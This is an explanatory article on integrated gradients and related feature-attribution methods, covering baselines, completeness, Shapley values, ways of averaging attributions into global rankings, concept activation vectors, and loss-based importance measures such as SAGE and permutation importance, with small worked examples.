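# What integrated gradients leaves out: global importance and feature interactions

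## What integrated gradients computes for one prediction

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It compares the network's output for one input with its output for a reference input, and divides the difference among the parts of the input, giving each part a number. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) still described it as the most widely used member of its family of methods.

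Integrated gradients covers one example at a time, so it does not show which parts of the input matter across a dataset. It also scores each part separately, so it does not show which parts act together.

### Features, gradients and attributions

For attribution, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. An image classifier returns a score for each label, so the user picks one score to attribute. A feature is one part of the input, such as a column of a table, a pixel of an image, or a token (a word or piece of a word). An attribution is a number that gives one feature's share of one output.

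People use attributions mainly to check whether a model relies on sensible parts of its input. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that looked like lesions. IG also revealed a fault in a network that classifies questions by answer type, where the word "charles" pushed the network towards predicting a yes-or-no answer.

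Attribution is easy in a linear model. The output is a constant plus a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a feature's value, and each term is that feature's contribution. A neural network has no single coefficient for each feature, but it does have a gradient with respect to each one, which is how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the gradient is the coefficient, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's value looks like a natural way to extend attribution to neural networks.

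The gradient fails to measure a feature's contribution where the output has levelled off, which researchers call saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so an attribution based on the gradient is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

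Large networks saturate too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post by IG's inventors on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, describes an image classifier that labeled a photograph "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Gradient times pixel value, summed over the whole image, came to only 0.000046. When the inventors dimmed the photograph step by step to black, nearly all of the change in the score happened below a fifth of the original brightness.

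### The baseline and the integral

The remedy is to collect gradients from many points instead of one. The user first picks a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as an all-black image. Then the user draws a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, computes the gradient at every point along it, and averages. Each feature's attribution is its average gradient times the amount by which the feature changed. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a network F, the attribution of feature i is

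IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the points on the line are 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying this by the feature's change of 2 gives x an IG attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output, whereas the plain gradient gave x an attribution of 0.

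A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With five steps, the slope in the example is 1 at x = 0.4 and 0.8, and it is 0 at x = 1.2, 1.6 and 2, so the result is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 101 steps, the result is 0.99.

The number of steps a real network needs depends on how sharply its output bends. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Newer language models tend to need numbers at the upper end of these ranges or higher. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. Falcon, Llama and Mistral models converged at around 500, while a Qwen model converged more slowly, so the researchers used 1,000 for it.

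The choice of baseline matters more than the number of steps, because the scores explain the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. For images they use black, though they note that pure noise would also qualify. For text they set every embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model) to zero. This baseline doesn't correspond to any actual text, but they justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

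No baseline is neutral in every respect. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero, because the method multiplies the integral by the difference between the two values. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore scores zero however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey show how the baseline changes the scores, using a function that multiplies two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each input gets ½, but with (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, because the first input is already 1 in the second baseline and only the second input changes.

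Averaging over many baselines, a variant called expected gradients, reduces the dependence on any one of them. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) uses it to trace a language model's uncertainty about a medical question back to the words of the question, with other medical questions as baselines. For text, the method scores every number in a token's embedding, so researchers must choose how to combine those scores into one per token. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by the length of the vector of scores, which discards the signs, and use the signed sum to check the arithmetic. The ranking scores therefore do not add up to the change in the output, although the raw scores do.

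### What the scores guarantee, and the choice of path

IG has several properties that its inventors state as axioms:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
- Linearity: if one network's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

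A feature that doesn't affect the function's output also gets an attribution of zero. Two networks that give the same output for every input get identical attributions, even if their internal structures differ.

Completeness follows from the chain rule of calculus. At each point on the line, the gradients times the changes in the features add up to the rate at which the output is changing, and adding up those rates over the line gives the total change. Users can also use completeness to check the numerical integration. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the difference between the sum of the scores and the total change is exactly the integration error, which is the missing 0.2 in the five-step example above. The check covers only the total, so with several features, an overestimate for one can hide an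 underestimate for another.

The straight line is a well-motivated choice of path, but the chain rule doesn't require it. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives the same total, though different paths divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only the straight line preserves symmetry. Other researchers then found counterexamples, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) recount in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The symmetry axiom covers only cases where two features have equal starting values and equal ending values, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn showed that the claim holds for paths along which no feature reverses direction, if a change of units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, must also leave the scores unchanged.

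Researchers have tried many paths other than the straight line, usually because the straight line crosses inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a half-dimmed photograph or a vector halfway between a word and a blank baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys several, including a guided path that moves the features with small gradients first, a path that gradually sharpens a blurred image, and paths that stay within what a generative model can produce. In a language-model example in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), IG gave outsized scores to tokens early in the text and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. The gradients near the baseline, where the inputs were least realistic, were large and dominated the average. One plotted example doesn't show how common the problem is, but the same thing could happen wherever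 the baseline is far from real text.

### The Shapley value

The best-known alternative to IG moves the features from baseline to input one at a time. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which features can be added. With two features there are two orders, so the first feature's Shapley value is

½ × [f(first only) − f(neither)] + ½ × [f(both) − f(second only)]

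where "first only" means that the first feature has its actual value and the second has its baseline value.

Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented IG, compare the two methods on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output is 1 if both features have their input values and 0 otherwise. Whichever feature is added first therefore contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. Along the straight line that IG uses, x₁ is always the smaller number, so the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and IG gives all the credit to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

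The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The number of orders grows as the factorial of the number of features, and a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Sarpong and Commey say exact calculation is practical only up to about 20 features, apart from special cases such as decision trees. Beyond that, programs sample some of the orders or fit an approximation.

### Local, global, and joint effects

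IG and the Shapley value, in the forms above, are both local methods. In Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a textbook chapter on explaining machine-learning models, local methods explain individual predictions, while global methods describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. The IG formula uses only one input and one baseline. People often average the scores over many examples to get a global ranking, but the axioms do not cover this extra step.

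Interactions concern a different matter, namely what two features do together. The pairwise interaction of two features is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) explain in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* that this quantity is zero when the features do not interact, because adding the second feature then has the same effect whether or not the first is present. Their example of a pair that should interact is a negation and the word it modifies, as in "not good". A feature's main effect is what it contributes on its own, with the others at the baseline. For two features, the formula means that the total change in the output is the sum of the two main effects and the interaction.

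Real models contain interactions that change with the example. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, analysed a medical-insurance model in which smoking had a large effect on its own and also interacted with the remaining features. The interaction changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. Oh notes that a single score per feature cannot show whether the feature acts alone or only in combination with others.

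Four small functions illustrate the possibilities. Each takes two switches, x₁ and x₂, which are 0 when off and 1 when on. Both switches are off in the baseline.

| Function | Formula | Both off | x₁ only | x₂ only | Both on | Pairwise interaction at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AVERAGE | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
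| XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In AND, neither switch does anything without the other, so the whole output is interaction. In OR, either switch is enough, so the separate effects add up to 2 while the joint effect is only 1. Oh describes AND-type relations more generally as those where other features amplify a feature's effect, and OR-type relations as those where other features already carry the same information and make the feature unnecessary. AVERAGE has no interaction, since each switch adds ½ regardless of the other. In XOR, each switch raises the output alone, but together they cancel. AND, OR and AVERAGE all get the same IG scores at (1, 1), ½ for each switch.

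IG's result depends on the formula as well as the outputs in the table, because IG uses gradients at values between off and on. We can also write OR as max(x₁, x₂), which has the same four outputs. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that the partial derivatives of this function do not exist anywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined along that line.

### The two limits in the developers' own words

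In the conclusion of their 2017 paper introducing integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that "we have not addressed the interactions between the input features" or the logic the network uses to combine them. They repeated this on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog and added that the method concerns a single input and "does not directly offer any global understanding of the network". Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extended the criticism about interactions to feature attribution in general, which identifies important features without explaining why they are important or how they interact.

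The IG tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also describes both limits. IG gives importances for individual examples, not "across an entire dataset", and for individual features, without explaining how those features interact and combine.

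## What happens when per-example attributions are averaged

Ranking features globally with integrated gradients (IG) requires reducing each feature's scores over many examples to one number, and the plain average is only one way to do it. Most research on this step uses SHAP, a method and Python package that computes Shapley values and fills in absent features from the dataset. The problems with averaging are largely the same for IG. By default, SHAP's beeswarm plot orders features by the mean absolute value of their scores. According to the package's *beeswarm plot* documentation page, this order emphasises broad average impact over rare but large effects, and users can find the rare effects by sorting by the maximum absolute value instead.

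### One dataset, three different winners

A small example shows how much depends on that choice. Take the function f = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃, with a baseline of 0 for every feature. Because the function is linear, each IG score is the coefficient times the feature's value. In the data:

- x₁ is always 1, so it always scores 2.
- x₂ is +1 in half the examples and −1 in the other half, so it scores 3 or −3.
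- x₃ is 10 in one example out of 100 and 0 in the rest, so it scores 10 once and otherwise 0.

| Summary | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | x₁ |
| Mean absolute value | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | x₂ |
| Root mean square | 2 | 3 | 1 | x₂ |
| Maximum absolute value | 2 | 3 | 10 | x₃ |

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared score. For x₃, the squared score is 100 in one example out of 100, which averages to 1.

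Each feature ranks first under at least one summary. The signed mean ranks x₂ last because its positive and negative scores cancel, even though switching x₂ from −1 to +1 changes the output by 6. The mean absolute value avoids cancellation but gives x₃ almost no importance, even though x₃ dominates the output in the one example where it is active. The maximum ranks x₃ first because of that single example, which could be a data-entry error.

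The scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline of x₁ moves from 0 to 1, x₁ scores 0 in every example and under every summary. Both results are defensible. The model uses x₁, but x₁ never varies in this dataset, so it cannot explain why one prediction differs from another.

Expected gradients averages IG scores over baselines drawn from the data, and the signed mean of the resulting attributions across examples can lose all its information. Swapping an input with its baseline reverses the sign of every IG score, because IG then follows the same line in the opposite direction. If every example serves as both an input and a baseline for all the others, each feature's scores average to zero.

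Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, combine two averages of the attributions to decide which parts of a large time-series dataset to keep. They rank the features once by the size of the signed mean and once by the mean absolute value, cut each list where the scores level off, and keep only the features on both lists. This method is meant to play down features whose effect changes sign, so it would tend to discard x₂ in the example above. In experiments on real datasets, they removed 80–90% of the data, and classifiers trained on the rest were about as accurate as those trained on all of it.

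### What becomes of completeness

The signed mean preserves completeness, so the three signed means in the example add up to 2.1, the average output minus the output at the baseline. The mean absolute values add up to 5.1 and the root mean squares to 6, and neither total corresponds to a change in the output. A feature's percentage of the total absolute score is therefore not a percentage of the model's output or of any change in it. The sum of the maxima doesn't correspond to a change in the output either, since each feature's maximum can come from a different example.

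Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, found a way to avoid cancellation and still have a meaningful total. They multiply each IG score by the amount by which the true answer y for that example exceeds the average answer, and then average over the dataset:

score of feature j = mean of [IGⱼ(x) × (y − mean of y)] / (σ_f × σ_y)

Here σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and of the true answers. The scores add up to the correlation between predictions and true answers. This follows from completeness, because each prediction equals the sum of its IG scores plus a constant, and the constant drops out when y is measured from its average.

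Suppose the model in the three-feature example predicts perfectly, and x₂ and x₃ vary independently. The scores are 0 for x₁, 0.90 for x₂ and 0.10 for x₃, which add up to 1, the correlation between the predictions and the true answers. The per-example attributions of x₂ no longer cancel, because they are negative in the same examples where the true answer is below average. The constant feature x₁ gets 0 with any baseline.

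Individual scores can still be negative. Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict the contrast of a photograph from the brain activity of the person looking at it. The first visual area of the brain had a strongly positive score, and the next areas had negative ones. They warn against concluding that the model would do better without the areas with negative scores, which probably correct overestimates from the first area. Other methods directly measure how much predictive power each feature supplies, instead of averaging attributions.

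### The root mean square at Apollo Research

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, met the same problem inside neural networks. They wanted to know how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next, where a feature is a direction in the layer's activations (its internal values). Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, computed an IG attribution Aᵢⱼ(x) of feature i to feature j for every example x, and summarised each pair by

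Eᵢⱼ = √(mean over x of Aᵢⱼ(x)²)

The team first looked for a more principled definition by applying IG to measures of a feature's size over the whole dataset, instead of to its value in one example, but found cases where positive and negative attributions cancelled. They settled on the root mean square as a workable alternative, while acknowledging that it does not satisfy completeness. Squared attributions cannot cancel, so Eᵢⱼ is zero only if the attribution is zero in every example. In the version for language models, however, the formula adds up a feature's contributions from different token positions before squaring, so these can still cancel.

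Other interpretability researchers objected. One doubted that completeness is worth having at all and saw no reason to care about the gradient at the baseline. The reply was that attributions hardly count as attributions without some limit on their total. That argument supports completeness for single examples, but it doesn't justify using the root mean square, which has no fixed total.

Another objection was that averaging hides behaviour specific to a few cases, so tools for studying individual examples might be more useful. The team answered that for a single example, the direction in a layer that mattered for the output is trivially the direction of that example's activations, so every example would become its own feature. Only a dataset shows which directions the network reuses. They also wanted to measure only the strength of each connection, and argued that a sensitive enough threshold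 would catch connections that matter in a handful of examples.

The threshold would have to be very sensitive. A connection that scores 10 in one example out of 10,000, and 0 in the others, has a root mean square of 0.1. A connection that scores 0.1 in every example has the same root mean square, so no threshold can separate the two connections.

Replacing one feature by its baseline value takes a single run of the network, while IG takes many. The team argued, however, that IG needs fewer runs to score every pair of features in two layers. With d features per layer, the number of runs grows roughly as d for IG and as d² for replacing features one pair at a time.

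Bushnaq and colleagues found more relevant and more sparsely connected features than a standard method did in two small networks, one trained on modular arithmetic and one on images, but they found no substantial improvement in two small language models. The language model result comes from testing the whole method, including its choice of directions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the root mean square.

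Related work on splitting a network's parameters into functional parts has since moved towards ablation, or removing a part and measuring the effect. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) used plain gradient attributions, and listed them as a possible source of fragility and IG as a potential remedy. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate which parts matter, and tests the estimates by ablation.

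### A score of zero for a feature that matters

Absolute values and squares prevent cancellation between examples, but they don't help if a feature's score is already zero in each example. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that this can happen with SHAP. They built a function of two features and used data points that all lie on a ring. The output varies with the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every data point.

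The failure occurs because SHAP combines feature values from different examples. Many of these combinations fall off the ring, where there are no data, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values there so that the terms in the SHAP formula cancel. Their example therefore shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it occurs. IG also evaluates the network away from the data, though their proof concerns only SHAP.

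Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table independently before computing the scores, then average the absolute values as usual. They prove that a feature with a small average on the shuffled data can be dropped with little effect on the output. This guarantee is useful for deciding which features to discard. However, shuffling may create unrealistic rows, such as one that pairs a child's age with an adult's income, so the ranking partly reflects how the model behaves on inputs that will never occur in practice.

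### Comparing summaries on real data

*Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021) studied how practitioners use these rankings. The study began with interviews of ten machine-learning developers in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. All ten ranked features by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, even though some knew that this could miss rare but influential features.

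The researchers then compared four summaries of SHAP scores:

- the mean absolute value
- the range, from the lowest score to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the fraction of examples in which the feature is among the three with the largest absolute scores

In the three-feature example above, the range is 0 for x₁, 6 for x₂ and 10 for x₃. The typical range is the same for x₁ and x₂ but 0 for x₃, because it leaves out the single example where x₃ is active.

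One of their models used the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high values. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were among the top three for 34%, despite a lower mean absolute value (0.43 against 0.73).

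The other model used data from NHANES, a long-running US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count also had a large typical range. Okeson and colleagues concluded that the white cell count influences predictions for a larger group of people, while the range of the red cell count may come from outliers.

Seven of the ten developers took part in the main study. Each saw one of the two models, first with the usual ranking and then with all four rankings, and explained what the model had learned and how they would debug it. Disagreements between the rankings helped them decide what to investigate. The top-three ranking led one developer to check the diastolic blood pressure data and find a group of patients with readings below 20, which were probably missing or mistyped values.

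The extra rankings also made the developers less sure of their earlier answers. One said of the four plots, "I'm not sure which one to trust". The researchers had hoped for this effect because they thought the developers were too confident in the single ranking. The developers complained mainly about the time it would take to compare rankings. The study cannot show how most developers would react or whether they would end up with better models, because it had only seven experienced users, sessions of about an hour and the same order of presentation for everyone.

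### Importance and direction

None of these summaries shows whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the output. Even the signed mean is 0 for x₂ in the three-feature example, although raising x₂ always raises the output. An attribution's sign shows whether the feature's value raised or lowered the output relative to the baseline, which can differ from the effect of increasing the feature.

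Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose reporting direction separately. They pick the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, then fit a linear regression that predicts the model's output from those features alone. For each feature, their table gives the importance, the regression coefficient and a confidence interval. For the table as a whole, it gives fidelity, which is the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces, and stability, which is how little the coefficients change when the regression is repeated on resampled data.

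They prove that the more important of two features can have no overall direction of effect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, x₁ is symmetric around zero, and the output is a large multiple of x₁² plus a small multiple of x₂. Then x₁ is more important, but its coefficient is zero because high and low values of x₁ raise the output equally.

Kim and colleagues then tested the table on models trained on seven real datasets. For a power-plant dataset, every selected feature had a clear direction and fidelity was 0.98. For a bike-rental dataset, 36% of the selected features had confidence intervals that included zero and fidelity was only 0.40, so a list of "positive" and "negative" features would have misdescribed the model. Fidelity was not enough by itself, because a model of California house prices had a fidelity of about 0.78 but by far the least stable coefficients of the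 seven.

The confidence intervals do not account for the fact that the features were selected using the same data. A linear regression also cannot represent an effect that changes direction, so the table can show that a feature has no clear overall direction, but not what the feature does instead.

### The alignment problem

All of these summaries are meaningful only if a feature means the same thing in every example. That holds for a column in a table, such as age, but usually fails for pixels and tokens. Lelièvre and Chen point out that a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph and a network can still classify it as a cat. The pixel in the top left corner may show an ear in one photograph and a curtain in the next, so its average score describes neither. Lelièvre and Chen restrict their method to data where positions are stable, such as brain scans mapped to a common anatomy or centred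 images of handwritten digits.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that text has the same problem. The fifth token may be a subject in one sentence and a verb in another, and sentences differ in length. Researchers who look for circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a task, often avoid the issue by adding up each connection's scores over all positions. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, by ranking the connections twice, once by adding the signed scores and then taking the absolute value, and once by taking absolute values before adding. The two lists of the top 1% of connections differed by 17%, compared with about 4% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data.

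They solve this by labelling the parts of each sentence by role and averaging by role instead of position. In a sentence about how long a war lasted, "war" gets the label "subject", and so does the two-word phrase "Black Plague" in a similar sentence. In two language models and three tasks, this gave a better trade-off between the size of a circuit and how well it reproduced the full model's behaviour. The method requires sentences with a similar structure, so it suits a narrow task better than ordinary text. The averages also keep their signs, so opposite effects in different examples can still cancel.

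Another option is to group examples with similar attributions and summarise each group separately. This can separate different patterns of behaviour, but it doesn't give a pixel a fixed meaning.

### Concept activation vectors

A more radical answer is to stop scoring pixels and score concepts that people choose, such as "striped". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced this approach as Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They argued that attribution maps explain one picture at a time and leave people to work out a conclusion about the whole class by eye. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a user would:

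1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

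The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which the zebra score would rise. It covers the whole class, wherever the stripes appear in each photograph. Even a random set of photographs produces a vector, so users repeat the procedure with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose average score does not differ significantly from 0.5.

To test the method, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always correct for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. The researchers estimated whether each network relied on the picture or the caption by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched these estimates. They also asked 50 people to judge the same thing from attribution maps made with IG and one other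 gradient method. These people were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. No comparable group judged from TCAV scores.

TCAV lacks some of IG's advantages. It uses only the gradient at the example itself, so saturation can be a problem again. Its scores do not sum to a meaningful total, and it can test only concepts that someone has thought of.

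Later research found that the scores are also unstable. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that the score for the same concept and class can be inconsistent across layers, with examples from image classes such as "dock" and "lionfish". According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), scores can shift substantially after small changes to the concept's example photographs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that part of the instability comes from counting signs. If a concept has almost no influence, its computed effect on each photograph is close to zero, and small errors in the vector decide whether it counts as a yes or a no. More concept examples make the vector more accurate, but the result for a truly neutral concept is still effectively random. Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes or no with a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the size of the effect relative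 to its uncertainty, so an effect near zero counts as about ½. They also recommend computing one vector from all the concept examples, instead of the usual method of splitting the examples to compute several vectors and averaging the scores.

A concept's score also includes the influence of other concepts that tend to occur with it, a problem that *ICON decomposition* describes and that soft votes do not solve. If most of the striped things in the example photographs are animals standing in grass, "striped" could get a high score for zebras because the network recognises them partly by the grass.

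## Global importance measured by predictive power

The summaries in the previous section rank features by how far they move a model's output. Another approach is to rank them by how much they improve its accuracy, and the two rankings can disagree. Suppose the true answer is x₁ + x₂, but a model predicts x₁ + 2x₂, and each feature is independently −1 or +1 with equal probability. With a baseline of 0, the mean absolute integrated gradients (IG) score is 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. Yet x₂ adds no accuracy, because the model would predict x₁ without it and miss by x₂, and using it makes the model miss by the same amount in the opposite direction, for a squared error of 1 in both cases.

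### The predictive power of a set of features

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define importance through the loss, which is a measure of a prediction's error, such as the squared error. The predictive power of a set of features S is the amount by which knowing those features reduces the expected loss:

v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(x_S), y)]

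Here ℓ is the loss, y is the true answer and E is the average over the data. f_∅ is the model's average prediction, which uses no features. f_S(x_S) is the model's average prediction when the features in S have their actual values and the others are unknown.

In the example above, the average prediction is 0 and its expected loss is 2. Knowing x₁ reduces the loss to 1, so v({x₁}) = 1. Knowing x₂ alone leaves the loss at 2, so v({x₂}) = 0. Knowing both gives a loss of 1, so v({x₁, x₂}) = 1.

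This definition describes one trained model. Covert and colleagues also define a universal version, which describes the data because it uses the best possible model for each set of features. The two versions are equal if the trained model is the best possible and the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With cross-entropy, v(S) is then the mutual information between the features in S and the answer, which is how much those features reduce uncertainty about the answer.

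### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct way to measure a feature's importance is to train a second model without it and see how much the loss rises. Researchers call this feature ablation or leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). It requires training one extra model for every feature.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, avoids retraining. The user shuffles one feature's values across the test examples and measures how much the model's loss rises. Because shuffling is random, users usually repeat it and average the results.

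XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, shows how these methods treat features that are predictive only together. Suppose the switches are fair and independent, the model is perfect, and the loss is squared error. With neither switch known, the best prediction is the average, ½, and the loss is 0.25. Knowing one switch doesn't reduce the loss, because the other is still on half the time and the best prediction remains ½, so neither switch has predictive power alone. Knowing both reduces the loss to 0, so the total predictive power is 0.25.

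Retraining without one switch raises the loss from 0 to 0.25, so each switch scores 0.25. Shuffling a switch changes its value in half the examples. Each change flips the prediction and produces a squared error of 1, so each switch has a permutation importance of 0.5. The two permutation scores add up to 1, which is four times the total predictive power.

Shuffling the switch increases the error twice as much as removing it, because the model still relies on the shuffled value. A model without the switch can limit its error by predicting ½, while a model with a shuffled switch makes confident predictions that are wrong half the time. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* that the factor of two holds generally for an ideal model with squared error, provided that the random replacement values fit the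 example's other features. Shuffling meets that condition when the features are independent.

Duplicated information causes the opposite problem. Suppose the answer is a fair switch and the dataset contains that switch in two identical columns. The total predictive power is again 0.25. A model retrained without one column uses the other, so each column scores 0. Permutation importance depends on how the model uses the two columns. If it uses only the first, the scores are 0.5 and 0. If it averages them, each scores 0.125.

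### How SAGE divides the credit

Covert and colleagues proposed SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importance) to account for all sets of features. It scores each feature by its Shapley value, calculated for predictive power instead of the model's output. In XOR, the switch that comes first adds nothing and the second adds 0.25, so each averages 0.125 over the two orders. For the identical columns, whichever comes first adds 0.25 and the other adds nothing, so each also averages 0.125. SAGE scores add up to the model's total predictive power.

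| Score for each feature | XOR switches | Identical columns |
|---|---|---|
| Training on that feature alone | 0 | 0.25 |
| Retraining without it | 0.25 | 0 |
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | depends on the model |
| SAGE | 0.125 | 0.125 |

SAGE gives sensible scores in both cases, but the scores are identical even though each XOR switch is useless without the other, while either of the two columns can replace the other. A SAGE score therefore cannot show whether a feature complements the others or duplicates them. Comparing the first two rows of the table reveals the difference.

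Exact calculation requires every subset of the features, so Covert and colleagues estimate the scores by sampling:

1. Draw one example with its true answer, and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the model's average prediction and compute its loss for this example.
3. Reveal the next feature in the order. Fill in the features that are still hidden with values from other examples, run the model on each combination, and average the predictions.
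4. Compute the loss of this averaged prediction, and credit the fall in loss to the feature just revealed. A rise counts as negative credit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until all features are revealed.
6. Return to step 1 with a new example and order, and average each feature's credits over all the rounds.

The procedure stops when every score's standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores run from 0 to 0.5, every standard error must be below 0.005. Halving the standard errors takes about four times as many rounds. The rule works poorly when all features matter equally, as in XOR, because the gap then shrinks towards zero along with the standard errors.

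### Explaining the loss instead of the output

SAGE also averages local explanations, but these explain the loss instead of the output. For one example, the benefit of knowing the features in S is ℓ(f_∅, y) − ℓ(f_S(x_S), y), and averaging this over the data gives v(S). The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these benefits, with the same weights for every example. Computing Shapley values for each example and then averaging them therefore gives the same scores as averaging the benefits first and then computing Shapley values.

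Shapley values of the loss reduction can be averaged without taking absolute values, because positive and negative values cancel when a feature improves some predictions and worsens others. In the model that predicts x₁ + 2x₂, the value for x₂ is +2 when the two features have the same sign and −2 when they have opposite signs. The average is correctly 0, since x₂ helps as much as it harms.

The same idea works for IG. Treat the loss for one example as the function to explain, keep the true answer y fixed, and apply the usual IG formula. By completeness, the resulting scores, IGᵢ(loss), add up to ℓ(F(x), y) − ℓ(F(x′), y), where F is the network, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. Averaging over the dataset preserves the sum:

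Σᵢ mean of IGᵢ(loss) = mean of ℓ(F(x), y) − mean of ℓ(F(x′), y)

The averaged scores therefore divide the mean change in loss between the baseline and the real inputs among the features. If their signs are reversed, a positive score means that the feature improves accuracy. For squared error, the gradient of the loss is 2(F − y) times the gradient of the output, so this version weights each gradient by the prediction error at that point on the line. In the x₁ + 2x₂ example with a baseline of 0, the averages after the sign change are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, the same as the SAGE values.

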